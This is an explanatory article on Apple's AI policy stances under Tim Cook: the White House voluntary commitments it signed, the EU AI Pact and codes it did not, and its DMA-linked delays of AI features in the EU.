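# Apple under Tim Cook: voluntary AI commitments and the AI features withheld in the EU

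## Background: Cook's Apple, its AI products and three kinds of rule

Between June and September 2024, Apple took three positions on AI rules that are hard to reconcile. In June it said it would withhold its new AI features from users in the European Union that year, citing the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. On 26 July it signed the White House commitments, voluntary promises on AI safety, security and trust that the Biden administration had been collecting from companies since July 2023. In September the European Commission, the EU's executive, named the first signatories of its own voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, and Apple was not among them. In June 2026 Apple again withheld an AI product, Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its assistant, from European iPhones and iPads.

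Apple was responding to different kinds of rule when it signed an AI pledge in Washington and withheld AI features in the EU. The pledge was voluntary, while the law Apple cited for withholding the features carries fines and is not an AI safety law.

### Tim Cook and the handover to John Ternus

Tim Cook was chief executive when Apple made all of these decisions. He joined the company in 1998 and became chief executive in 2011 (Apple, 2026). In April 2026, Apple announced that John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, would succeed him. Ternus took over on 1 September 2026, and Cook became executive chairman of the board.

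Apple's yearly revenue nearly quadrupled under Cook, from $108 billion in fiscal 2011 to more than $416 billion in fiscal 2025. On the day of the handover, the Associated Press valued the company at $4.6 trillion in *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (ABC News, 2026). Services, which include the App Store, now bring in more than $100 billion a year, so EU rules on how apps reach the iPhone affect a large and growing part of Apple's revenue.

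The only duty Apple named for Cook's new post was engaging with policymakers around the world. Within weeks he had met Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president (Mendes, 2026, *Tim Cook meets EU chief Ursula von der Leyen, discusses child safety*). *Tim Cook Gives Apple’s New CEO the Same Advice Steve Jobs Gave* (Quintet, 2026) reports that Cook told *The Independent* in October that global policy was now his focus. Ternus inherited the decision on whether and how to launch Siri AI on European iPhones, while Cook continued to handle much of the discussion with governments.

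### Apple Intelligence and Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence is a set of generative AI features that Apple announced in June 2024. It includes tools that rewrite and summarise text, tools that generate images, and improvements to Siri. In the results that Apple (2024) published that August, Cook called it a "breakthrough personal intelligence system". A personal AI assistant has to read a user's emails and messages to find a flight number or a date in them, so every new ability raises the question of who else can see the data.

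Apple's answer has two parts, which Cook explained in Good Morning America's *Tim Cook talks Apple's 50th anniversary, future of AI and privacy* (2026). The first is on-device processing, in which the phone's own chip runs the model and the user's data stays on the phone. The phone handles as many requests as it can this way. It sends requests that are too demanding to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI requests on its own servers. Cook described this as "a big device in the sky", with the same kind of security and architecture as the phone.

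Apple never receives data that stays on the phone, but a server must receive data to process it, so the data's privacy then depends on how Apple builds and runs the server. Apple later drew on this point in its argument against the EU. If a rival's assistant had the same access to messages and apps as Siri, the user's data could end up on servers that Apple neither designed nor controls.

Apple is willing to use outside technology. It is upgrading Siri with Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and Cook promised that the new version would keep Apple's privacy standards, as Cult of Mac's *Apple CEO commits to ‘personal and private’ AI for users* reported. Apple chose this partner and negotiated the terms. A legal duty to open the iPhone to any qualifying rival would take that choice away.

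Regulation did not cause every delay, as Apple Intelligence was late and incomplete everywhere, not just in the EU. Apple planned its first release for October 2024, a month after the rest of that year's iPhone software, and only in US English, according to Thurrott's *Apple is “Engaging” With Regulators to Bring Apple Intelligence to the EU*. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in September 2026 said Apple had a rough start in AI and had trouble with features it had promised nearly two years before.

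### Voluntary pledges, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act

Voluntary pledges, such as the White House commitments and the AI Pact, apply only to companies that choose to sign them. Officials and companies agree on the terms, and a company that breaks a pledge faces embarrassment and political pressure but no fine under the pledge itself. Signatories to the AI Pact pledge to start applying the principles of the AI Act before they become binding. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act once its duties take effect.

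The AI Act is the EU's binding law on AI systems and models. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted it, and it entered into force in August 2024. It covers companies of any size and from any country that put AI systems or models on the EU market, and its requirements are stricter where the possible harm is greater. A company that engages in a practice the Act bans outright can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act applies in stages, and its first duties took effect only in February 2025, so Apple could not have broken it in the summer of 2024.

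The DMA comes from the same legislators but binds only gatekeepers, companies that the Commission has designated for a named platform. As the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, control an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold a position that is entrenched or soon will be. The Commission designated Apple for its App Store in September 2023. It left out iMessage, Apple's messaging service, after Apple submitted evidence that the service was not such a gateway. The test does not consider nationality, and the gatekeepers include Booking.com and ByteDance, neither of which is American.

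The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaches the DMA up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeated infringements, and can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For systematic breaches it can, as a last resort, make a company sell part of its business. A 10% fine based on Apple's fiscal 2025 revenue would be more than $41 billion. The Commission has so far stayed far below that limit. The Next Web's *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (2026) mentions a fine of €500 million over App Store rules on steering customers to offers elsewhere.

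The DMA is meant to promote competition. The Commission wants other companies to be able to challenge a gatekeeper on its own platform, and it applies the law's existing duties to AI that is part of a designated platform. The most important duty for Apple's AI features is Article 6(7), which requires gatekeepers to let other companies' apps and devices use the same operating-system features as their own products, free of charge. This duty does not depend on whether a model is biased, easy to misuse or dangerous.

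The pattern of Apple's withholding fits this reading. In August 2024, *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all* (Meyer, 2024) reported an exception for Mac users. The Commission has designated Apple for the operating systems of the iPhone and the iPad, as The Next Web notes, but not for the Mac's. The AI Act does not distinguish between phones and laptops in this way, so if Apple had been withholding features because of that Act, it would have had as much reason to withhold them on the Mac.

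A dispute under the DMA is not by itself a dispute about AI safety, and a company could support strict AI safety laws while fighting the DMA without contradicting itself. Apple is the side that raises safety in the argument, by which it means the security of the phone and the privacy of what is on it. The disagreement is over how much of that protection Apple can control when the law requires it to accommodate rivals.

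### What Cook has said about regulation

Cook was calling for regulation years before Apple had an AI product. In November 2018 he told the news site Axios that the free market had not worked for privacy, and that government rules on how technology companies handle user data had become inevitable. Detrick (2018) noted in *Tim Cook* that Cook had predicted such rules before.

Cook gave his clearest statement of what he supports and opposes in European law in June 2021, when he spoke by video to VivaTech, a technology conference in France. He praised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and said that Apple would back rules that went further, according to MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook* (2021). He then criticized the draft DMA, which would have forced Apple to allow sideloading, the installation of apps from outside the App Store. Cook said that this would "destroy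 the security of the iPhone". MacRumors reports that he named the Digital Services Act, a related law, but the Reuters report carried by Rappler says he named the DMA, which contains the sideloading rule. Reuters also describes the remarks as his first in public on the DMA. He said that parts of the draft were good.

As evidence, Cook said that Android phones, which allow sideloading, had 47 times as much malware as iPhones. He attributed the difference to Apple's single store, where the company reviews every app. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Android differs from Apple's system in many other ways, such as the number of manufacturers and the speed of security updates. MacRumors commenters also objected that the Mac has long let users install software from anywhere, and nobody says this has destroyed its security. The EU passed the law anyway, and the European Commission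 says developers can now offer alternative app stores on iPhones and iPads.

Cook's preferences also match Apple's commercial interests. In the same interview he objected to lumping Apple together with Google, Facebook and Amazon, saying that the companies have different business models. Apple mostly sells devices and services. A strict privacy law most burdens companies that rely on targeted advertising, whereas a law that opens up the iPhone burdens Apple. Cook's concern for privacy may still be sincere, but his support for the GDPR is poor evidence of how he would receive a rule that hurt Apple's business.

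Cook made his fullest remarks on AI in an interview with the American television programme *Good Morning America* in June 2023, a year before Apple Intelligence. He named bias and misinformation as risks, "maybe worse in some cases", and said that the field needed regulation. *Apple CEO Tim Cook says Vision Pro is 'tomorrow's engineering, today'* (Zahn, 2023) also reported his view that regulation would struggle to keep up with such a fast-moving technology, so companies had to regulate themselves as well. Fortune (2023) understood him to want companies both to police themselves and to comply with whatever guardrails governments set.

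A week before the interview, hundreds of business leaders and public figures, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had warned that AI might cause human extinction, and the interviewer asked Cook about that risk. Saul's transcript, *Tim Cook was asked about extinction risks from AI*, shows that Cook responded with his remarks on guardrails and company ethics, without saying whether he shared the fear. One commenter under the transcript accused him of ducking the question. That is a fair description of the answer, but a short television interview about a new headset is weak evidence of what Cook believes. He also named no bill or regulator. He described companies holding themselves to standards while the law catches up, which is close to what the White House began asking of AI companies the following month.

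Cook's later comments were more guarded in public than in private. On an earnings call in August 2024, when Apple Intelligence was already being held back from the EU, he told investors that Apple was talking to regulators there and in China and first had to understand their requirements, Thurrott reported. He did not criticise the DMA in that answer. A year later, he told staff at an internal meeting that Apple should press regulators to stick to the intention of their rules "instead of these things that destroy the user experience and user privacy and security", according to The Star's *Apple CEO tells staff AI is ‘ours to grab’* (2025). Apple declined to comment on the meeting. Cook was talking about the scrutiny of large technology companies around the world and named no law in the quoted passage, but he had made the same complaint about the draft DMA in 2021.

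In March 2026 Cook returned to Good Morning America, where he was asked about criticism of his dealings with President Donald Trump. He replied that he engages on policy, not politics, and was pleased to find the administration accessible. About AI, he said that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that the outcome is in the hands of the inventor and the user. That view leaves open what the law should require of either.

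## The White House commitments Apple signed and the EU AI Pact it did not

Companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed two months later. Apple was the only company in the third round, signing on 26 July 2024, less than two months after it unveiled Apple Intelligence. The White House (2024) announced Apple's signing in one sentence of a long update on President Biden's executive order on AI.

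Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, called the signature a "natural outgrowth" of Apple's June product launch, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign* (2024). Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* suggested that Apple might be hoping to ward off regulators, but offered no evidence. Both explanations could be true, and signing also fitted what Cook had said a year earlier about companies regulating themselves while the law caught up.

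### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. A company that signs agrees to do the following:

1. Test its models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The tests should cover help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, control of physical systems, and bias.
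2. Share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and join a forum that develops common safety standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run it. Only staff whose work requires the weights should have access to them.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, either through new bounties and prizes or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.
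5. Mark AI-generated audio and images with a watermark or a record of their origin, and build tools that can check whether its system made a particular item.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations and red-teaming results.
7. Give priority to research on the harm AI can do to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and work to protect children.
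8. Develop advanced AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and support AI education for students, workers and the public.

Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as having a bug bounty programme that covers AI systems. Others are so broad that a company could meet them without changing anything. Apple, for example, would say it had been "advancing privacy" for years.

### Which promises reached Apple's models

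Under a scope clause at the top of the text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to those above a certain level of capability. This limits the main promises on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports. The promises on information sharing, research into social harms, and education have no such limit, so they applied to Apple as soon as it signed.

The White House published two versions of the clause. The July 2023 version set the level at the industry frontier, meaning models more powerful than any then on the market, where its examples included GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Apple's 2024 models were not in that class, so under the July wording Apple promised almost nothing about the models it was about to release. For more capable models, Apple went to other companies, first to OpenAI for ChatGPT and later to Google for Gemini.

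The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best one, which sets a much lower bar for Apple than the earlier version did. The first Apple Intelligence models were probably still not covered, because Apple had already announced them when it signed and they were its most advanced. A more powerful successor would be. The White House did not say which version Apple signed, though the September one seems more likely.

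The September text also says that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing an AI system, but it does not specify which company is responsible for what. This matters for the new Siri because Google signed in 2023 and has its own commitments to test Gemini and report the results. It is unclear how much of that work Apple should repeat.

The watermarking promise excludes audio and images that people can readily tell from reality. Its example is the default voices of AI assistants, so Apple has no duty under the promise to watermark Siri's standard voice.

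### No enforcement, before or after January 2025

The commitments contain no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* identified one indirect legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as deceptive. A case against Apple would be difficult because the agency would first have to show that a particular promise covered a particular model.

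By their own terms, the commitments last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after taking office in January 2025, but this did not undo the companies' promises, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Apple's commitments therefore still stand on paper, although the official documents are now on an archived website that is no longer updated. The Biden administration had never set up a way to monitor the promises, so the change of government removed political attention but no oversight.

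### How Apple scored

Wang and colleagues did some of that monitoring themselves. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using wording from the official text, and gave each of the 16 companies one point or none on each. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

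Apple came last, with 4 points out of 30 (13.3%). The next-lowest companies had 11 points (36.7%). The average was 53.3%, and OpenAI came first with 83.3%.

Apple earned its points for describing what its models can do, publishing AI safety research, working on privacy, and belonging to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a US government forum on AI standards. All 16 companies received the consortium point. Apple joined the consortium and announced Private Cloud Compute before it signed the commitments, so at least part of its small score was for things it was already doing.

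Apple missed several points on work it had partly done or had not described in enough detail. It said that it red-teamed its models but not which risks the tests covered. Its bug bounty programme included Private Cloud Compute but not the AI systems running on it. It planned to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had begun. They also gave Apple no point for safety evaluations, although they noted that it had published some on harmful output and adversarial prompts. With that point, Apple would have scored 16.7% and still been last.

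The scoring also favoured companies that make only text models. They automatically received all four watermarking points because they had no audio or images to mark. Apple, which makes image models, received none. Cohere, which builds text models for businesses, got four of its 13 points this way. Without the watermarking indicators, Cohere would have about 35% and Apple about 15%, which narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to under 20, still a large difference.

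Apple was also at a disadvantage because it had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while every other company had more than fifteen. The first group of signatories averaged 69.0% and the second 44.6%, although Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap reflects the first group's business practices more than its head start. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models.

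The study shows that Apple gave the public very little with which to check its promises, less than any other signatory. Its low score does not prove that it broke those promises. Only the commitment on public reports requires companies to publish much, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The study also scored each company's flagship model, and Apple's may have fallen outside the scope clause. Still, Apple could have published more without endangering trade secrets, for instance by listing the risks its red teams had tested.

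### The AI Pact

The AI Pact involves less technical work than the White House commitments and is tied to a law, the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (25 September 2024), every signatory makes three core pledges: to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI and preparing for the Act, to teach its staff about AI, and to identify which of its systems the Act is likely to class as high-risk, a category with stricter duties.

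Companies that sign the Pact can add optional pledges, and more than half of the first signatories did. The EU AI Office (2024), the Commission's department for AI, wrote several for organisations that use AI systems. These include pledges to map foreseeable risks to people's fundamental rights, keep high-risk systems under human oversight, and label deepfakes. They are cautiously worded, with qualifiers such as "to the extent feasible".

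Most of the Pact's core work is preparation that any company with high-risk systems in the EU would have to do anyway, so signing would have required little extra from Apple. For the same reason, the fact that Apple didn't sign is weak evidence of whether it intended to obey the Act.

Counts of the pact's first signatories vary because the European Commission kept updating its list. Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* gave 115, and Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* gave 116. The total has since passed 230. The Commission had received 105 progress reports after the first year, which is more follow-up than the White House arranged.

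Apple was not on the first list of EU AI Pact signatories, and it was still not on the European Commission's list in July 2026. The Commission warns that new names can take time to appear, but that does not plausibly explain an absence of nearly two years. Companies can sign until the AI Act fully applies, so Apple could have joined at any time since the first list.

### Whether Apple "snubbed" the Pact

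The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* treated the two companies' absence from the Pact as a rejection and linked it to their disputes with EU authorities. Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*, went further and called the three companies sceptical of the EU's new AI laws. Neither article quoted anyone from Apple. Meta said it was concentrating on complying with the AI Act and might join the Pact later, but Apple appears to have given no public reason for not signing.

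Apple's absence is harder to call a "snub" because other technology companies had not signed either. The Independent itself reported that Anthropic and TikTok were missing, and ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU’s AI Pact* adds Nvidia, Spotify and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic had been among the first to sign the White House commitments. Anthropic and Mistral later signed the EU's more demanding code of practice for AI models, so their absence from the Pact was evidently not a rejection of European AI rules in general.

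European Commission spokesperson Thomas Régnier urged every company to sign the pact, but said that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions".

Apple's dispute over the DMA may have kept it from signing the Pact, but this is unproven. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Booking.com all signed, even though they are also gatekeepers under that law. Apple may still have been reluctant to make a friendly gesture towards Brussels three months after blaming the DMA for withholding its AI features, though nobody at Apple has said so publicly.

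### Apple's record on other voluntary schemes

When Apple is missing from a list, the table uses "declined" only if Apple publicly refused to sign, "not eligible" only if the rules excluded it, and "not listed" for every other absence, including those with no publicly known reason.

| Scheme | Apple's position | Was it open to Apple? |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium, 2024 | Joined | Yes |
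| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Not listed | Unclear, but Samsung signed |
| White House commitments, July 2024 | Signed | Yes |
| EU AI Pact, September 2024 | Not listed | Yes |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Not listed | Very probably |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not listed | Probably |

Apple has not publicly refused to join any of these schemes, and no published rule clearly excluded it from any of them, so no row is marked "declined" or "not eligible".

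The consortium required the least of Apple. According to Apple World Today's *Apple among 200 tech companies participating in the AI Safety Institute Consortium*, about 200 organisations joined to help the US government develop standards for deploying AI safely. Membership shows that Apple was willing to take part in discussions with officials about those standards, but it is little evidence of what binding rules Apple would accept.

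Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at an international AI summit in May 2024, promising better risk management, accountability and transparency. Apple did not sign. It had not yet announced Apple Intelligence, and the commitments were meant for developers of the most advanced models. That is a reasonable explanation, but not a complete one, because its rival Samsung signed.

The most telling gap in Apple's voluntary commitments is the EU code of practice, which covers transparency, copyright and safety. The code helps companies comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta publicly declined, arguing that the code restricted innovation, and xAI signed only the chapter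 on safety and security.

Apple was not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. It very probably qualified, because the Commission lets any provider of a general-purpose model sign, and Apple builds language models that power a wide range of features. The Commission promises signatories simpler compliance and less paperwork.

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Apple, Amazon and Google, called the code disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Amazon and Google signed it anyway, so the association's statement is a poor guide to what Apple thought.

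The Paris Call came on 9 November 2026, when Ternus was already chief executive. Developers who signed agreed to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent testing "where appropriate", and to maintain ways to shut a model down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

Apple is on neither official list of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, while the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries and nine companies. The declaration mainly concerns the most advanced models, but the signatories include Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so a company did not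 have to be a leading developer to take part. Google, like Apple, did not sign.

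## How the Digital Markets Act reaches AI features, and the delays of 2024 and 2025

Apple could ignore the AI Pact without penalty, but it has to obey the DMA wherever the Commission has designated one of its platforms. For AI features, the main obligation is Article 6(7), which requires Apple to share operating-system features with rivals, known as interoperability.

### How Article 6(7) works

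The duty in Article 6(7) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies only to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a platform that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. It designated the iPhone's operating system, iOS, in September 2023. The Commission can also designate a smaller platform if it judges it an important gateway, as it did with the iPad's system, iPadOS, in April 2024. A gatekeeper has six months to comply after a designation, so when Apple announced its first delay in June 2024, the duty already applied to the iPhone but not yet to the iPad.

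The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give rivals the same access to iOS features that its own products have. If iOS lets Siri read the text on the screen, for example, the maker of a rival assistant is entitled to that access too. The duty applies to Siri because Siri uses features that iOS controls. The Commission has the power to designate virtual assistants, but it has not designated Siri.

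The access must be effective as well as free. The European Commission has told Apple that, for the features it has examined so far, a rival's product must work as well as Apple's own and must not require more cumbersome settings or extra steps from the user.

Apple may still protect the integrity of its operating system and devices, as long as its measures are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them. This exception does not mention privacy, which is Apple's main argument, whereas the DMA's separate rule on messaging services lets a gatekeeper protect "integrity, security and privacy". Apple therefore has a stronger case when it argues that a rival could damage the phone's software than when it argues that a rival might misuse information it reads there. Privacy still counts, because Article 8 requires gatekeepers to comply in ways that respect the GDPR and EU cybersecurity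 law.

The DMA's maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% if the Commission has found the same or a similar breach on the same platform in the previous eight years. Apple's €500 million fine was for breaching a different duty on the App Store, so it would not raise the maximum for a breach of Article 6(7) on the iPhone.

None of this applies to the Mac, because the Commission has not designated its operating system, macOS. Unless that changes, Apple can give its own services access to a Mac feature without giving other companies the same access.

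According to Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025), the European Commission considers it illegal for Apple to release certain features to its own users before it has brought them to other companies' products. The Commission says that Article 6(7) does not prohibit any launch and that the decision is Apple's alone. These accounts are compatible, because Apple can launch a feature whenever it likes if rivals get equivalent access, but has to wait or risk a fine if that access is not ready.

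### The announcement of June 2024

On 21 June 2024, eleven days after unveiling Apple Intelligence, Apple said it did not expect to release it in the EU that year because of "regulatory uncertainties" created by the DMA. Apple also withheld two features that do not depend on generative AI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch*. iPhone Mirroring lets people see and control their iPhone from a Mac, and the SharePlay Screen Sharing enhancements let someone control another person's screen during a call.

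Apple said the interoperability rules could force it to compromise the integrity of its products in ways that put privacy and data security at risk, SoundGuys reported. The exception to Article 6(7) also uses the word "integrity". Apple did not explain why the exception would not cover its concerns.

Within a week, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's head of competition policy, said at a public event that Apple's announcement was a "stunning open declaration" that it knew its AI would be another way of disabling competition where it was already strong. Her claim goes further than the evidence, since a company can fear an unclear legal duty without planning to shut out its rivals. But she was right that Apple was choosing not to launch where it would have to let others compete.

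Apple had already blamed the DMA in February 2024, when it announced that it would remove web apps from the iPhone's home screen in the EU. It cited security and privacy problems with opening that feature to other browsers. Apple reversed the decision on 1 March after talks with the Commission, which says that the removal was "neither required, nor justified, under the DMA".

### What changed by April 2025

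The delay did not cover Macs. When Apple released the first features in October 2024, users in the EU could use them in US English on a recent Mac, but not on an iPhone. Apple said the same month that iPhones and iPads in the EU would get them in April 2025.

Apple Intelligence came to iPhones in the EU with iOS 18.4, which Apple released on 31 March 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *PSA*, the update was also the first to make Apple Intelligence available in languages other than English.

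The wording of Article 6(7) did not change in the meantime. The Commission adopted two decisions on Apple's interoperability duties on 19 March 2025, less than two weeks before the release. But neither dealt with Apple Intelligence, and Apple had set the April date five months earlier. Apple appears never to have explained publicly what resolved its concerns.

Legal uncertainty is a plausible reason for the delay. EU lawmakers finished the DMA in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it was unclear how Article 6(7) applied to generative AI. Rivals might be entitled only to the access that Apple's models have, such as reading and rewriting text in any app. They might also be entitled to use the models themselves, since Apple builds them into the operating system. The exception for Macs supports this explanation because it matches the DMA's scope. However, a gatekeeper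 can ask the Commission whether its planned measures would comply, although the Commission may decline the request. Uncertainty also does not explain why Apple could name a date in October, when nobody had settled these questions.

Language is a better explanation for the April release date than for the delay itself. Apple lost little by waiting until April, because most people in the EU would not have wanted an assistant that worked only in US English. But Apple gave the same English-only features to European Mac owners, and Ireland, where most people speak English, also had to wait.

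Apple may also have been bargaining. It announced the delay as the Commission was preparing to rule on its app store changes, and European customers who missed out were likely to blame the EU. From September 2024 the Commission was also deciding in detail how much access Apple had to give other companies, with a legal deadline of 19 March 2025. Apple may have chosen April partly because it would know the outcome by then. However, bargaining is unlikely to have been its only reason for the delay, because it got no visible concession on AI before it released the features.

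Apple most likely delayed the features because it faced a real legal risk and had little to lose by waiting. The risk had shrunk by April because Apple had postponed the most ambitious part of the product everywhere, a version of Siri that would draw on a user's messages and take actions inside apps. Writing tools and image generators need much less access to the rest of the phone, so Apple had less to share with rivals.

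### The specification decisions of March 2025

The Commission's two decisions of 19 March 2025 were specification decisions, which set out in binding detail how a gatekeeper must meet a duty. The Commission did not find in them that Apple had broken the law, and it imposed no fine, but it can fine Apple for failing to comply with them.

One decision covers nine features that connect the iPhone to other devices.

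| Feature | What other companies' products gain | Deadline for Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Smartwatches can show iPhone notifications and let users reply | 1 June 2026 |
| Background execution | Companion apps can keep working when they are not on screen | End of 2026 |
| Automatic audio switching | Headphones can switch between a phone and a computer | 1 June 2026, with one part due a year later |
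| Fast device-to-device Wi-Fi | Headsets and other devices can exchange large amounts of data with the iPhone | iOS 26, with a newer standard to follow |
| Close-range file transfer | Developers can build alternatives to AirDrop | End of 2026 |
| Media casting | Developers can build alternatives to AirPlay | End of 2026 |
| NFC, a short-range wireless link | iPhone apps can load payment card details onto a ring or bracelet | End of 2025 |
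| Proximity pairing | Headphones can pair when a user brings them near the iPhone | 1 June 2026 |
| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | Devices can join networks that the iPhone already knows | End of 2025, with some data due by 1 June 2026 |

None of these nine is an AI feature, but the decision also affects future products. When Apple adds a function to one of them for its own devices, it must make that function available to other companies at the same time.

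The other decision sets rules for companies that request access to anything else in iOS or iPadOS. Apple must decide within 20 working days whether a request is eligible and present a project plan within 40. It then has 6, 12 or 18 months to develop a solution, depending on difficulty, and no more than 24 months in total. Developers can appeal a refusal to a review board inside Apple and then go to an independent conciliator, whose recommendation binds the two sides only if both agree. Apple must keep what it learns from these requests away from the teams that build its competing products.

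Free Software Foundation Europe, a non-profit that promotes free software, used developers' accounts to assess the interoperability process and found it costly, slow and uncertain, according to MLex's *Apple falls short on DMA interoperability rules, software industry’s report says*. Large companies are waiting too. Mehrotra (2026), in *Apple doesn’t want to share this AirPods feature with Meta*, reported that Apple was building AirPods-style pairing for Meta's devices and aimed to deliver it in spring 2027. That is well after the June 2026 deadline for proximity pairing, although the work for Meta may go beyond what the decision requires.

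Apple challenged the specification decisions in the EU's General Court at the end of May 2025. iDrop News' *Apple Confirms EU Digital Markets Act Is Blocking New iPhone Features* noted that Apple had to keep complying while its appeals ran. In July 2026 Apple lost a separate challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026). That case did not concern the requirements in the specification decisions.

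### iPhone Mirroring and Live Translation

iPhone Mirroring is still unavailable in the EU, more than two years after Apple announced it. Some users had expected iOS 18.4 to bring it along with Apple Intelligence, but it did not. Apple's *iPhone Mirroring*, a support page that already covers macOS 27, confirms that the feature is missing, and Godard (2026), in *iPhone, iPad, Mac*, still listed it as absent in October 2026.

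Although people use the feature on a Mac, part of it runs on the iPhone, and Article 6(7) covers iOS. If a Mac can control an iPhone, the maker of a Windows laptop could ask for the same access. Apple says it has not found a way to allow this without putting all the data on the phone at risk.

Thurrott's *Apple Explains Why Mac Users in the EU Can't Use iPhone Mirroring* gives a different reason, which is Apple's fear that the Commission will one day designate macOS and require Macs to mirror Android phones as well. This argument is weaker because the duty does not exist, and the same fear did not stop Apple from releasing Apple Intelligence on European Macs.

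AirPods Live Translation, by contrast, is available in the EU. Reports that it is blocked there date from September 2025, when Apple launched it elsewhere. The feature uses Apple Intelligence on the iPhone to translate another person's speech and plays the translation through the wearer's AirPods. 9to5Mac reported that the block applied only to people who were in the EU and had an Apple account registered there. French, German and Spanish were among the first languages the feature supported, so language was not the obstacle.

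Fortune (2025) explained that, under the DMA, Live Translation would also have to work with earbuds from other brands. Apple said it needed time to ensure this did not expose users' conversations to other companies. On 4 November, in *Live Translation on AirPods expands to the EU* (2025), Apple announced that the feature would reach the EU the following month and again blamed the delay on the engineering work the DMA required. It arrived with iOS 26.2, about three months after its release elsewhere.

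Apple said little about what that work was, as the developer Michael Tsai pointed out in *AirPods Live Translation Expands to the EU* (2025). Heise online's *AirPods Pro and AirPods 4* gives a partial explanation, reporting that Apple had to revise the interface that controls where the iPhone sends sound. That would fit the duty to let other headphones use the same audio features. Live Translation is the best evidence for the Commission's claim that Apple can launch an AI feature and comply with the DMA. Apple's claim that some features are much harder to open up is best supported by iPhone Mirroring.

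### Apple's campaign against the DMA in 2025

Apple became more openly hostile to the law in 2025. At a Commission workshop in Brussels that summer, Kyle Andeer, an Apple vice president for legal affairs, said the company had already decided to delay features it had announced that month. According to TechRepublic's *Apple*, he named Visited Places, which keeps an encrypted record of where a user has been, as one of them.

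The Commission was then preparing its first review of the DMA and had asked companies and the public for their views. In a public statement on 24 September, Apple asked regulators to "take a closer look" at the law's effects on users but did not call for repeal. In its formal submission, Apple called for the EU to repeal the DMA and replace it with a more suitable law. The public statement was in the company's name and did not quote Cook.

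Apple's strongest complaint was about personal data. It said other companies had asked for the complete content of notifications and the full history of Wi-Fi networks users had joined, which could reveal visits to a fertility clinic or a courthouse. The concern is reasonable, but the Commission's decision on connected devices lets users choose which notifications each device shows. Apple said the Commission had not accepted privacy and security as valid reasons to refuse a request. The Commission says users' safety was a primary factor in its decisions and that it consulted outside security experts.

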